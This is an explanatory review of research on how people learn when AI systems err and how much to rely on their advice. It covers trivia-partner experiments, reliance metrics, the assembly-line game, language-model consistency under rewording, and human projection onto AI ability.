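The most detailed attempt to reconstruct users' mental models from their predictions is *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023), by Kelly, Kumar and colleagues. In January 2023 they had 203 online workers in the United States each answer 16 sets of 12 multiple-choice trivia questions, with four sets each on art history, video games, cities and maths. After every set, participants estimated how many questions they and a partner had each got right. Half were told that the partner was an "AI system", and half that it was a person, with a name such as Anna or Felix. More accurate estimates of the partner's score earned a larger bonus.

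The human partners' scores came from the five best and five worst performers among 34 people in a pilot study. Kelly and colleagues then picked language models that did about as well on each topic. These were versions of UnifiedQA and Zero-shot-CoT, which are far weaker than current systems, so their scores are a poor guide to AI today. But because the AI and human partners performed about equally well, differences between participants' estimates for the two must come mainly from their beliefs about AI.

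A third of the participants never saw their partner's scores, so they had to estimate them from their assumptions. On average, they rated an AI partner 3.0 points out of 12 above themselves and a human partner 0.8 points above. When they thought they had done badly on a set, they also lowered their estimate for a human partner. Their estimates for the AI depended much less on how they thought they had done.

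An estimate of 6 out of 12 is ambiguous, because the participant may think that the partner is weak or that the questions are hard. Kelly and colleagues separate the two with item response theory, a method widely used in educational testing. In its simplest form,

*x*ᵢⱼ = *f*(*a*ᵢ − *d*ⱼ)

where *x*ᵢⱼ is person *i*'s score on question set *j*, *a*ᵢ is the person's ability and *d*ⱼ is the difficulty of the set. The function *f* turns the difference into a whole number from 0 to 12, with some randomness. Nobody can observe ability or difficulty directly, but a computer can work backwards from many people's scores. If almost everyone does badly on a set, it is probably hard, and anyone who does well on it is probably able.

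The same equation works for beliefs:

*x*ᵒᵢⱼ = *f*(*a*ᵒᵢ − *d*ᵒⱼ)

Here *x*ᵒᵢⱼ is the score participant *i* expects the partner to get. The other two terms are the participant's estimates of the partner's ability and of how hard the set is for the partner. The fitted equation describes the participant's mental model, whether or not that model is accurate.

Kelly and colleagues used the equation to test whether people think of an AI as having one general ability or a separate ability for each topic. They fitted both versions to the first 12 sets and used them to predict each participant's estimates for the last four. The typical probability that the equation gave to a participant's actual estimate of the AI was about 16% with one ability and about 18% with four abilities, compared with 8% for picking a score at random. So people see an AI as better at some topics than others, but allowing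 for this improves the predictions only a little.

Participants also expected the AI's abilities to rise and fall together, much more than another person's, even after seeing scores that showed otherwise. So those with a low-accuracy AI partner soon lowered their estimates for all four topics, although they had been underestimating it on maths and video games. By the last round, their estimates for the different topics were still too close together.

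Participants who saw their partner's scores changed their estimates quickly over the first four to six sets and slowly after that. At the end, those with a high-accuracy partner still rated the AI about 0.6 points above an equally accurate person. The gap was 0.2 points for low-accuracy partners.

A further comparison tested whether people base their view of a partner's abilities on their view of their own. For human partners, the model that fitted the data best was one in which participants started from their view of their own abilities and adjusted it up or down. For AI partners, a model with no link to participants' views of themselves fitted slightly better. People seem to judge a human partner by comparison with themselves and to form a more separate view of an AI.

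The experiment measures beliefs about scores, which limits what it can show about the error boundary. A participant who correctly expects 9 out of 12 on a topic may have no idea which three answers are wrong. The feedback also consisted of scores, so participants had little chance to learn anything more specific. Trivia players recruited online also may not think about an AI the way a radiologist thinks about a program she uses every day.

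### Following and refusing advice

Most experiments measure what people do with an AI's advice. The simplest measure is how often they agree with it, but a user who agrees with the AI 90% of the time may have reached the same answers independently. Of the 22 experiments in Raees and Papangelis' review, 16 report the accuracy of people's final decisions, but this depends on both the user's skill at the task and how they handle the advice.

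In *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) propose that people first decide alone, then see the AI's advice, and then make a final decision. The first decision, the advice and the final decision can each be right or wrong, so there are eight possible outcomes. An older approach looks only at the advice and the final decision. The table compares how the two approaches classify the eight outcomes.

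| First decision | AI's advice | Final decision | Older approach | Schemmer and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Right | Appropriate | Correct switch |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Underreliance | Incorrect refusal |
| Right | Wrong | Right | Appropriate | Correct refusal |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Overreliance | Incorrect switch |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Overreliance | Not counted |
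| Wrong | Wrong | Right | Appropriate | Not counted |
| Right | Right | Right | Appropriate | Not counted |
| Right | Right | Wrong | Underreliance | Not counted |

They then calculate two rates, for which *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) writes out the formulas:

correct switching = correct switches / all cases where the person was first wrong and the AI was right

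correct refusal = correct refusals / all cases where the person was first right and the AI was wrong

Researchers call these relative AI reliance (RAIR) and relative self-reliance (RSR). About half the experiments in Raees and Papangelis' review use them.

The difference between the two approaches can be large. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) combines ten datasets with over 41,000 judgements on tasks such as diagnosing skin lesions and spotting deepfakes. Some of the data date from 2019 and involve AI systems that are now obsolete, but the figures are still useful for what they show about the people. In every 100 cases, the AI was wrong in about 23. The person had first given a different answer in 13 of those, and had made the same mistake alone in the other 10. People switched to the wrong advice in a fifth of the 13 cases, or two or three times. If they also kept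 the ten wrong answers they shared with the AI, the older approach would count 12 or 13 cases of overreliance, although the AI's advice had replaced a right answer with a wrong one in only two or three.

Because Schemmer and colleagues' two rates leave out cases where the user and the AI agree, they also miss some good uses of what the user knows about the AI. A doctor who knows that a program often misreads a certain kind of scan may be suspicious when it agrees with her, look again, and find that they were both wrong.

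Berger and colleagues found that when people disagreed with the AI, they switched to its answer in 34% of cases where it was right and refused it in 80% of cases where it was wrong. They refused so many wrong answers because they refused most advice. If a switch to right advice counts as a hit and a switch to wrong advice counts as a false alarm, these averages give a *d*′ of about 0.43, which is very low.

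Even that much discrimination may have little to do with knowing the AI. Berger and colleagues also calculated what would happen if a second person, who hadn't seen the AI's answer, settled each disagreement. This person would side with the AI in 71% of the cases where it was right and 53% of those where it was wrong, for a *d*′ of about 0.48. Diagnoses made without the AI therefore separated its right answers from its wrong ones about as well as the choices of people who had seen its advice. A high rate of correct refusal may reflect skill at diagnosing skin lesions rather than knowledge of where the AI fails.

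People who decide before seeing the AI's answer may be reluctant to change their minds, so a low rate of correctly switching to the AI's answer may be partly due to the order of the steps. Outside the laboratory, people often see the AI's answer before forming their own.

Researchers have good reason to report the two rates separately, because a single combined score could hide how an explanation affects each one. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that included examples raised correct switching compared with explanations that only pointed to features of the case, but lowered correct refusal compared with no explanation. The margins of error are wide, but the pattern suggests that the examples made people more willing to follow the AI whether it was right or wrong.

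Combined scores can rise even when people have learned nothing. Suppose an AI is right 80% of the time and a user follows half its advice at random. The user responds correctly in 50% of cases. If the user follows 60% at random instead, the figure rises to 56%. Something like this may have happened in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), where explanations raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. Their effect on how often people followed the AI did not differ measurably between right and wrong advice, so the paper warns against concluding that the explanations helped people tell the two apart.

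### Paying to use the AI

Asking users to bid for the use of an AI tool measures their confidence in it more finely than a yes-or-no question. In Anthis and colleagues' experiment, 577 participants watched a tool attempt ten diagrams and fail on one, three or five of them. They then bid for the chance to use the tool themselves and receive 50 cents if it produced the right diagram. A computer drew a random price, and participants who had bid at least that much paid the price and used the tool. Because the bid determined whether they bought the chance but not what they paid, their best choice was to bid what the chance was worth to them. For someone who cares only about the money, a bid of 25 cents implies a belief that the tool will succeed half the time.

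Average bids fell from 27 cents after one error to 24 cents after three and 21 cents after five. If bids reflected only expected success, these would imply expected success rates of 54%, 48% and 42%, though participants had just watched the tool succeed 90%, 70% or 50% of the time. This gap doesn't prove that they ignored what they saw, because low bids could also reflect a dislike of effort or of losing money, or doubts about their own prompting, since they had to write the tool's instructions themselves. Bids are probably better for comparing groups than for measuring an individual's beliefs.

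Anthis and colleagues also varied whether the errors came on simple or complex diagrams. The bids hardly differed, at 23 cents after errors on simple diagrams and 25 cents after errors on complex ones. But participants also rated statements such as "Using AI increases my productivity" before and after the task, and errors on simple diagrams lowered these ratings more. Perhaps the errors changed people's view of AI in general without changing what they would pay for this tool. The ratings result could also be due to chance, since it is significant only in a one-sided test (*p* = 0.036).

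In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people's ratings of how much they relied on an AI correlated only moderately (0.425) with how often they followed its recommendations, accounting for about 18% of the variation in behaviour. Even a perfect correlation would show only that people know how often they follow the AI. Someone who accurately reports following 80% of its advice may still be rejecting good advice and following bad advice.

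## Which patterns of error people can learn

Two AI systems can make the same number of mistakes, yet the limits of one can be much easier to learn than those of the other. Users of a translation program that fails only on idioms will soon notice the pattern, but if its mistakes have nothing in common, they may not learn to predict them even after years of use. In their 2019 experiments, Bansal and colleagues tested what makes an error boundary easy to learn by varying how simple the boundary is to state, how consistently errors follow it, and how many features each case has.

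### Simplicity, consistency and number of features

Bansal and colleagues describe an error boundary as a rule made up of conditions. The rule "the AI is wrong when the patient is young and has low blood pressure" has two conditions joined by "and". If the AI is also wrong about old patients with high blood pressure, the rule becomes more complex, because a user has to remember two separate groups.

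A rule for when an AI errs is perfectly consistent if the AI is always wrong on cases that fit the rule and always right on the rest. Most real rules have exceptions. The outcome may depend partly on chance, or the AI may have learned a simplified pattern that gets some borderline cases wrong. Exceptions also occur when the AI has information that the user lacks, such as test results that a doctor hasn't read.

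The number of features matters because it determines how many rules might be true. If each case has three features with two possible values each, there are 12 possible rules with two conditions. With six features, there are 60.

### The assembly-line game

Players had to say whether each object on an assembly line was defective. An AI called Marvin recommended an answer. The player could accept it, for the 4-cent gain or 16-cent loss described earlier, or press a "compute" button, which gave the right answer but earned nothing. After each choice, the player saw the result.

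The game chose at random what made an object defective, so players could not get better at spotting defects. They could earn more only by learning when Marvin was wrong. Some features are more eye-catching than others, so Bansal and colleagues varied the features that predicted Marvin's errors from player to player, while keeping the rules equivalent. Marvin might fail on red squares for one player and on blue circles for another.

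In one player's game, the AI system, Marvin, was wrong about every small circle and right about everything else. The player could see three features of each object. Early on, the player accepted Marvin's answer on a small red circle, lost money, and soon began refusing its answers on small red circles. But the player kept accepting its answers on small blue circles, and lost money several times before refusing those too. After another mistake on a small red circle, the player apparently worked out, around round 45, that colour didn't matter, and made the right choices from then on.

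For much of the first half of the game, this player's mental model of Marvin's errors was too narrow. A mental model can also be too broad, as when a player refuses Marvin's answers on all small objects. With these payoffs, accepting a wrong answer because the model is too narrow costs the player 16 cents, while refusing a correct one because the model is too broad costs only the 4 cents the player would have won.

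Forty-five rounds is a long time to learn a rule with two conditions and no exceptions, especially with feedback after every choice. Few people who use AI at work have such a good opportunity to learn.

### What made a rule hard to learn

On average, players came closer to the best possible score as the game went on. They scored lower when Marvin failed on two separate groups, such as red squares and small circles, than when it failed on one. Scores also generally fell as the objects had more features.

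For a given number of features, scores rose when a single group of errors had more conditions, which Bansal and colleagues attribute to the errors being more specific. A longer description of one group seems to burden users less than a second group does.

To test consistency, they changed how often Marvin was wrong about objects that fitted the rule and objects that didn't.

| Chance of error if the object fits the rule | Chance of error if it doesn't | Share of players choosing correctly |
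|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | Rises towards 100% |
| 85% | 0% | Rises towards 100% |
| 70% | 0% | Rises towards 100% |
| 85% | 15% | Stays near 50% |

Players could cope with a rule that usually held, as long as Marvin made no errors outside it. Even then, exceptions made them warier. The 70% condition had more rounds in which Marvin was right but fewer than half the players trusted it. When Marvin also made errors outside the rule, players barely improved.

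The payoffs may explain part of that last result. When Marvin is wrong 15% of the time outside the rule, accepting its answers there earns an average of 1 cent, compared with 4 cents when it is never wrong there. Even a player who knew the rule perfectly would have had little reason to accept any of its answers, so some of the apparent failure to learn could have been caution.

The samples were also small. Bansal and colleagues hired 25 online workers for each condition, then removed the lowest-scoring quarter to exclude people who weren't trying. If they did this separately for each condition, about 19 people remained in each. With 19 people, a share of 50% in any one round has a margin of error of about 22 percentage points.

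Removing low scorers also removes people who tried hard and failed to learn, so the results overstate how well an average player does. The comparisons between conditions are probably more reliable. If more people failed to learn in the harder conditions, removing them would make those conditions look easier than they were, so the true differences would be larger than reported.

*Navigating AI Errors* (2026), in the proceedings of the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society, notes that few earlier studies compared different patterns of AI error.

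The diagram experiment by Anthis and colleagues varied the pattern by placing errors on either simple or complex diagrams, and people's bids for the tool hardly differed. But both patterns are easy to state. Anthis and colleagues suggest that people may accept an AI whose strengths are quite unlike a person's, provided they can see clearly what those strengths are. A calculator is far better than any human at arithmetic and can't hold a conversation, yet people rely on it without hesitation. The researchers propose testing this idea with an experiment that also varies how easily people can learn the pattern.

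### Do language models' errors follow a rule?

Bansal and colleagues wrote the rule that Marvin's errors followed. No one writes such a rule for a language model's errors, and a request to a language model has far more than three features, including its topic, length, wording and everything earlier in the conversation.

Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, looked for groups of questions that would be worth warning users about. They judged each group by two measures:

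coverage = the model's errors in the group / all the model's errors

error ratio = wrong answers in the group / right answers in the group

A group with high coverage accounts for many of the model's errors. If the group also has a high error ratio (wrong answers divided by right ones), users can avoid relying on the model there without losing too many right answers. The minimum error ratio is 0.5, so the model is wrong at least one time in three in any group that qualifies.

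They applied this to 4,900 school maths problems, grouped by the 49 curriculum standards they test. For GPT-3.5-turbo, five groups passed, which together contained 37.6% of its errors. For the stronger GPT-4o, only one group passed, and it contained 11.2% of the model's errors. A user who learned to avoid that topic would still face almost nine-tenths of GPT-4o's errors, and might give up as many as two right answers for every wrong one avoided. This resembles the condition in which Marvin's players made almost no progress, in that errors occur both inside and outside the pattern a user could learn.

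A broader rule can cover every error but be of little use. On a set of multiple-choice maths questions, GPT-3.5-turbo exceeded the limit in every subject, so "don't use it for maths" covered all its errors. That rule is easy to remember, but it doesn't help users decide which of the model's maths answers to accept.

Both models are now well behind the best systems, and the results depend on the cutoff and the categories. A more accurate model will have fewer groups above a fixed cutoff even if its errors are just as clustered. Curriculum standards may also be the wrong way to sort the problems. GPT-4o's errors might have formed a neater pattern if the problems had been grouped by, say, the size of the numbers involved.

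### The same question in other words

A rule based on topic depends on the model treating two versions of the same question alike. Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Same Question, Different Answers* with 13 models and four sets of questions. They had a language model reword each question, then used automatic checks to discard versions whose meaning had changed. People who reviewed about 1,250 of the pairs agreed in 92% to 98% of cases that both versions had the same meaning.

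The table gives the results for GPT-4.1, one of the strongest models in the study. SimpleQA and TruthfulQA contain factual questions, and the other two sets contain maths problems.

| Question set | Right in the original wording | Right by the most common grade | Most common grade differs from the original | Grades vary between wordings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | 38.3% | 38.4% | 14% | 30% |
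| TruthfulQA | 76.3% | 75.1% | 9% | 21% |
| GSM8K | 94.0% | 93.6% | 3% | 15% |
| MATH-500 | 94.4% | 90.9% | 5% | 8% |

On SimpleQA, average accuracy hardly moved because gains on some questions offset losses on others, but the grade changed on 14% of the questions. Some of these changes were between a wrong answer and no answer, since "not attempted" is a separate grade. A user who had learned which questions GPT-4.1 could answer would sometimes be wrong simply because the next person worded the question differently.

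Larger models' grades changed less often. On GSM8K, the most common grade differed from the original on 18% of questions for the smallest Qwen 3 model and 4% for the largest.

### The same question asked again

Faghih and colleagues tried to exclude chance by running the models at temperature zero, which makes them choose the most likely next word every time, but this doesn't remove chance completely. In *Large Language Models for Fault Localization* (2025), GPT-4.1 mini searched each computer program for faulty lines 13 times at temperature zero. Its answers varied for 42% of the programs in one collection and 71% in another. Some of the changes that Faghih and colleagues attribute to wording may therefore be due to chance.

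Wording seems to affect a model's output beyond random variation. According to *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026), GPT-4o mini produced distinct outputs in about 24% of runs when the prompt stayed the same and 57% when it varied. Those figures count any difference in the text, including harmless ones, so they don't measure how often a right answer became wrong.

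Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, measured success directly. They gave 15 models tasks that take several steps, such as changing an airline booking for a simulated customer, and ran each task five times. Their consistency score is the average over all tasks of

(2*p* − 1)²

where *p* is the share of runs that succeeded. A task scores 1 if every run succeeds or every run fails, 0.36 if four out of five succeed, and 0.04 if three do.

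Consistency was low for all the models, including recent ones, and had improved much less than accuracy. In Princeton's *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, GPT-5.2 had an accuracy of 60.3% and a consistency of 0.80 on 26 tasks. In Princeton's *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, GPT-5.5 had an accuracy of 79.5% and a consistency of 0.83. A consistency of 0.83 means that roughly a fifth to a quarter of the tasks had mixed results.

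Users cannot see some of the causes. Rabanser and colleagues list tiny rounding differences in the computer's arithmetic and the number of other requests the server is handling at the time. No amount of experience would let a user include these in a mental model.

GPT-5.5 also got a perfect score for coping with reworded instructions, but this score compares only average accuracy before and after the rewording. An average can stay the same while many individual answers change, as the SimpleQA results show. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) reports no reliable shift in the average choices of four recent models after rewording 262 questions about what to protect first, but individual choices may still have changed.

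### Are better models more predictable?

Researchers disagree about whether errors become more or less random as models improve. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) sampled at least 30 answers to each question from each model and divided the model's error into a consistent part and a random part. The random share grew as models reasoned longer. It was smaller in larger models on easy questions, but on the hardest questions it tended to stay level or rise with model size.

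The random share can grow without making a model harder to use. A model that errs once in 100 tries has a random share close to 1, but it is far more dependable than a model that gives the same wrong answer all 100 times, which has a random share of 0. Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026) also criticise the measure in *An Investigation of Model Coherence*, and find that most conventional measures of consistency show the opposite trend on the same data.

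Graham and colleagues argue that much of the apparent inconsistency in models' answers comes from questions that are ambiguous or that give the model no reason to prefer one answer. They wrote 175 questions meant to avoid both problems, such as whether it is fine to drive home after four beers. They then asked 16 models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.4, each question 20 times. Depending on the model, all 20 answers took the same position on 71% to 94% of the questions.

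These results fit the mixed results on airline tasks. Most of the 175 questions have clear-cut answers, while some of the airline tasks are barely within a model's ability. A model that always succeeds or always fails at a task is consistent by definition, so mixed results come from the tasks in between, where users most need to know what to expect.

A user who gets a wrong answer, switches the model to a higher effort setting and then gets a right answer will probably credit the setting, although asking again without changing it might have worked just as well. *ReasonBENCH* (2025) compares effort settings on three reasoning models, with ten runs each, and finds no reliable difference in quality after accounting for variation between runs.

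People can still learn that a model is weak at a certain kind of task, but they have to learn it as a probability, which takes many more examples. Suppose a model is right 70% of the time on tax questions, and its errors are random. A user who asks ten questions has a 38% chance of seeing two errors or fewer, and could then reasonably conclude that the model is right at least 80% of the time.

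## What people assume about an AI from its first answers

After one or two answers, too few to estimate an AI system's success rate on each kind of task, most users already expect it to do well or badly on questions they haven't asked. Someone who sees a language model solve a college physics problem will probably expect it to manage simple arithmetic, but may have no better idea of how well it knows Japanese literature. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, call the pattern behind such expectations the human generalisation function.

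### How far one answer carries

To measure this function, Vafa and colleagues asked online participants how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly. Participants then saw how a model had answered a different question and could revise their estimate. The survey never named a model. Its 16,347 questions came from 79 tasks, ranging from law and literature to reasoning puzzles.

In a pilot with random pairs of questions, participants usually left their estimate unchanged. To find pairs that changed people's estimates, the researchers ran the survey in seven rounds. After each round, they trained BERT, a small language model from 2018, to predict which pairs would do this, and drew most of the next round from those pairs. They collected 18,972 judgements in total. Because the researchers favoured pairs likely to change estimates, the judgements show how people generalise but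 not how often.

The researchers then tested BERT on 492 new pairs. Given one pair that had changed people's estimates and one that hadn't, it correctly identified the one that had 81% of the time. A simpler method that uses only whether the model's answer was right was correct 60% of the time, and one that also uses whether both questions came from the same task was correct 69% of the time. So people share some ideas about which questions are related. The 81% probably overstates BERT's accuracy, though, because the researchers chose test pairs for which the predictions were extreme.

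BERT also predicted that people would be more likely to change their estimates after a wrong answer (46% on average) than after a right one (32%). In one example, seeing a model correctly answer a basic question about colour is unlikely to change how people expect it to do on a complex chemistry question, but seeing it get the colour question wrong is more likely to.

### Human projection

Dreyfuss and Raux (2025), in *Human Learning about AI*, argue that people reason about an AI much as a teacher would about a pupil, assuming that what is hard or easy for people is hard or easy for the AI. They call this habit human projection.

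In their model, a user thinks of ability in a subject as a single scale and of tasks as running from easy to hard, as in item response theory. The user can't observe how hard a task is for the AI, so he or she relies partly on how hard it is for people:

perceived difficulty = *λ* × difficulty for people + (1 − *λ*) × difficulty for the AI

Here *λ* is the degree of projection, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete).

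Suppose a user thinks an AI is equally likely to be strong or weak at maths. A strong AI would solve 96% of easy problems and 60% of hard ones, while a weak AI would solve 80% of easy problems and 20% of hard ones. The table shows what the user should conclude from a single answer if these assumptions are correct.

| What the user sees | Chance that the AI is strong | Expected success on another hard problem |
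|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 50% | 40% |
| Wrong on an easy problem | 17% | 27% |
| Wrong on a hard problem | 33% | 33% |
| Right on an easy problem | 55% | 42% |
| Right on a hard problem | 75% | 50% |

When a person fails an easy problem, that is strong evidence of weakness, because strong solvers rarely fail easy problems. Solving one is only weak evidence of skill, since weak solvers usually manage it too. But if an AI fails easy problems as often as hard ones, its failure on an easy problem is no more informative than its failure on a hard one.

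### Predicting ChatGPT's maths results

Dreyfuss and Raux tested the model with 414 multiple-choice problems from TIMSS, an international school test. They measured each problem's difficulty by the share of adult test-takers who got it wrong. The August 2023 version of ChatGPT 3.5 answered 82% correctly, against 67% for the average person, and its success was unrelated to how difficult the problems were for people. That version is long obsolete, but the experiment is about what people expected of it.

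In the experiment, 911 participants predicted ChatGPT's success on a sample of the problems, and 222 others predicted the success of a randomly chosen person. They tried to solve each problem first, so they had some sense of how hard it was. For every 10-point rise in a problem's difficulty, predicted success fell by about 3 points for ChatGPT and 7 for a person. Participants gave ChatGPT roughly a 90% chance on the easiest problems and 65% on the hardest, although its real success rate hardly changed.

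The gentler slope for ChatGPT could mean that people project only partly, or that they think machines are good at maths, since a strong solver's success falls off less as problems get harder. Dreyfuss and Raux compared the predictions for ChatGPT with those of the 10% of participants most optimistic about the human solver, and the slopes were nearly the same. This favours the second explanation, although that 10% was only about 22 people.

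About 800 participants then saw whether ChatGPT had solved one other problem, and revised their prediction for a hard one. The researchers estimate that seeing ChatGPT solve one of the hardest problems raised predictions about 13 points more than seeing it solve one of the easiest. Seeing it fail one of the easiest lowered them about 5 points more than seeing it fail one of the hardest. The model predicts this pattern, but the effect of failures is fairly small.

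Participants' predictions accounted for 39% of the variation in people's success but only 0.2% of the variation in ChatGPT's. This comparison exaggerates the difference because people's success on each problem is averaged over about 40 people, while ChatGPT's is a single right or wrong answer, which is harder to predict.

Dreyfuss and Raux don't insist that projection is a mistake. Someone who knows nothing about how a system works needs an initial assumption, and assuming a single scale of ability lets them learn from a few answers. A user who kept a separate record for every kind of task would avoid this false assumption but might take much longer to learn anything useful.

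### Two useless answers about car seats

Projection can also affect how people judge an AI's misunderstandings. Dewey, a chatbot that answers parenting questions on ParentData.org, compares each question with prepared questions and shows the answer to the closest match, which is sometimes the wrong one. When a user asked "What's the best car seat to buy?", it gave advice about brands of baby food. When another asked the same thing in slightly different words, it explained where in the car to install the seat.

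Dreyfuss and Raux found five pairs of useless answers in Dewey's real conversations, in which one mistake was more reasonable than the other. In one pair, parents rated both answers as useless, but they thought a reasonable person would have a median 13% chance of making the mistake about installation and only a 0.5% chance of making the one about baby food. Dreyfuss and Raux showed the answers to 905 people who were parents, were expecting a child or were trying to have one. Each participant read three good answers and then two useless ones, which were either the more reasonable or the less reasonable members of their pairs.

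The less reasonable errors reduced people's estimates of Dewey's accuracy by 80% more than the other errors did, and their trust by 75% more. Afterwards, participants could choose a link to either the chatbot or a collection of articles. Of those who had seen the less reasonable errors, 39% chose the chatbot, compared with 49% of the rest. Only 1.3% of the first group (about 6 people) and 3.3% of the second (about 15) used it within three weeks, so the result for actual use is based on very few people.

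Most of Dewey's answers are good, so participants who gave up on it because of the baby food answer were probably too harsh. But their inference had some basis, because a chatbot that is bad at matching questions may well make more bizarre mistakes than a good one, and they had little evidence about which kind Dewey was.

In *New Research Highlights the Psychology, Policy of AI and Algorithms*, Zaino (2025) interviewed Raux, who suggested that developers might take these reactions into account in training, since some mistakes damage trust more than others. But training a system to make only reasonable mistakes could make its mistakes harder to spot, because advice about installing a car seat looks like an answer at first glance, while advice about baby food plainly doesn't.

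### Morgan and the black box

If people think of ability as a single scale, they should tend to use an AI for everything or for nothing. Suppose an AI beats people on hard maths problems but not on easy ones. A manager who sees it outperform the staff on the hard problems concludes that it is more able overall and gives it the easy ones too. Kelly and colleagues' participants expected an AI's abilities to rise and fall together, and *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) reports that beliefs carry over from one task to another.

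Dreyfuss and Raux tested whether a less human presentation weakens this tendency. They gave 117 participants 60 maths problems, half easy and half hard. People solved 78% of the easy problems and 23% of the hard ones, while the AI solved 66% of each. For every problem, participants chose a person or the AI and saw whether their choice solved it. They then decided who should solve a final ten problems of each kind.

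Half the participants worked with "Morgan", which had a human-like logo and typed out a sample answer. The other half worked with a "black box", which the instructions described without reference to a human.

| Final decision | Morgan | Black box | Expected successes out of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI for everything | 34% | 15% | 13.2 |
| AI for hard problems, people for easy ones | 55% | 73% | 14.4 |

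Using the AI for everything was a small mistake here that lost participants about one problem in 20. Even with Morgan, more than half the participants chose the best split, so most did not draw an all-or-nothing conclusion after seeing 60 results.

In an earlier sample of 309 people, fewer used the black box for everything, but no more of them chose the best split. Dreyfuss and Raux think many misjudged which set was harder, so they told the later participants which problems were at grade-school level and which were at high-school level. The drop in using the AI for everything appeared in both samples, but decisions improved only in the later one.

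Participants also began with lower expectations of the black box. They expected it to solve 75% of the easy problems, compared with 89% for Morgan, which alone could have discouraged them from using it on those problems. Dreyfuss and Raux still found a difference after adjusting for these expectations. The earlier sample provides more direct evidence that the presentation changed how people generalised. In that sample, people's final estimates for easy and hard problems were correlated for Morgan but almost unrelated for the black box.

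### Gaps between good answers

Researchers often call AI ability "jagged", because a system can do one task well and fail at another that looks similar. *Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?* (2026) describes the pattern as easy to observe and hard to explain. In a small artificial task, it traces part of a network's failures to an intermediate calculation the network had learned unevenly. Users of a large system can't see such calculations, so they have to guess the system's limits from its answers.

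*A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (Gans, 2026) compares the range of possible tasks to a river and an AI's knowledge to the pylons of a bridge across it. At a pylon, the AI knows the answer. Between pylons, it has to fill in from what it knows on either side, and its error is greatest in the middle of a long span. A user who sees a right answer learns that a pylon is nearby, but not how far away the next one is.

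If the spans are alternately 2 and 8 metres long, their average length is 5 metres. But the long spans make up 80% of the bridge, so the average span under a person crossing it is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 metres. A user can therefore meet more errors than an average over spans would suggest. Doubling the number of pylons shortens the spans to 1 and 4 metres, which makes the crossing safer, but the longer spans still make up 80% of the bridge. In this model, a better AI makes smaller errors, but its performance stays just as uneven. That follows from Gans' assumption that added knowledge spreads across all tasks alike, and developers who worked on the weakest areas could do better.

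### Why a more capable model can do worse

Vafa and colleagues give an example of an improvement that hurts users. One model answers every arithmetic question correctly and nothing else. A second model answers every question in both arithmetic and multivariable calculus, but fails at single-variable calculus, which is normally taught before it. Users see that the first model can only do arithmetic, so they don't use it for anything else. They see the second model do multivariable calculus and trust it with all three subjects, including the one it fails.

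If each subject has 100 questions and, as before, a right answer earns 4 cents and a wrong one loses 16 cents, users of the simple model earn $4. Users of the more capable model gain $8 on 200 right answers but lose $16 on 100 wrong ones, so they lose $8 overall. They would earn more than the simple model's users only if a wrong answer cost less than 4 cents.

To see whether this happens with real models, Vafa and colleagues scored eight of them by how well people's expectations would match their answers. They used BERT to estimate *b*, the chance that a person would give an answer of being right after seeing one other answer. The score is

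(Σ *b* over right answers + *α* × Σ (1 − *b*) over wrong answers) / (number right + *α* × number wrong)

where *α* is how much more a wrong answer counts than a right one. A user who relies on the AI only when at least 99% sure corresponds to an *α* of 99. The table shows three of the eight models.

| Model | User needs to be 50% sure | 90% sure | 99% sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca (7B) | 0.466 | 0.397 | 0.392 |
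| Llama-2 (70B) | 0.512 | 0.393 | 0.381 |
| GPT-4 | 0.569 | 0.408 | 0.379 |

Of the eight models, GPT-4 scores best when users need to be only 50% sure and worst when they need to be 99% sure. Vafa and colleagues conclude that larger models can give people false confidence and so do worse where mistakes have serious consequences.

The scores support a weaker claim. At 99%, right answers hardly count, so the score is roughly the average doubt people would have about a model's wrong answers. People would give GPT-4's wrong answers about a 62% chance of being right, and Alpaca's about 61%. This gap is small for a test based on 500 sampled question pairs.

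Dividing by the number of wrong answers also removes GPT-4's main advantage, which is that it gives fewer of them. Suppose one model gets 20 of 100 answers wrong and another gets 60 wrong, and users accept wrong answers at those rates. They would accept about 12 wrong answers from the better model and 37 from the worse one. So GPT-4's errors may have been slightly harder to foresee, but that doesn't show that people would have been safer with Alpaca.

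### When errors on easy tasks made little difference

Before collecting data, Anthis and colleagues registered a prediction that errors on simple diagrams would put people off more than errors on complex ones. The small gap in their 577 participants' bids, 23 cents against 25, could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.161).

This conflicts less with Dreyfuss and Raux's results than it seems to. With a 50-cent prize, each cent in a bid represents 2 percentage points of expected success. Given the margin of error, the true difference could be as large as about 3 cents, or 6 points. Dreyfuss and Raux's estimate for failures was about 5 points. Anthis and colleagues planned their sample to detect a difference of about 5 cents, or 10 points, so they could easily have missed an effect of about 5 points.

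Another reason to expect no difference, even from people who project completely, is that everyone watched the tool attempt the same ten diagrams. Those who saw it fail on simple ones also saw it succeed on complex ones, so the bad and good impressions offset each other. In the maths example, an AI that fails an easy problem and solves a hard one has a 37.5% chance of being strong, and so does one that solves the easy problem and fails the hard one. The figures in that example follow the simplest form of item response theory, in which only the number of right answers matters for judging ability when the questions are the same. Dreyfuss and Raux's participants saw a single result, so nothing offset it.

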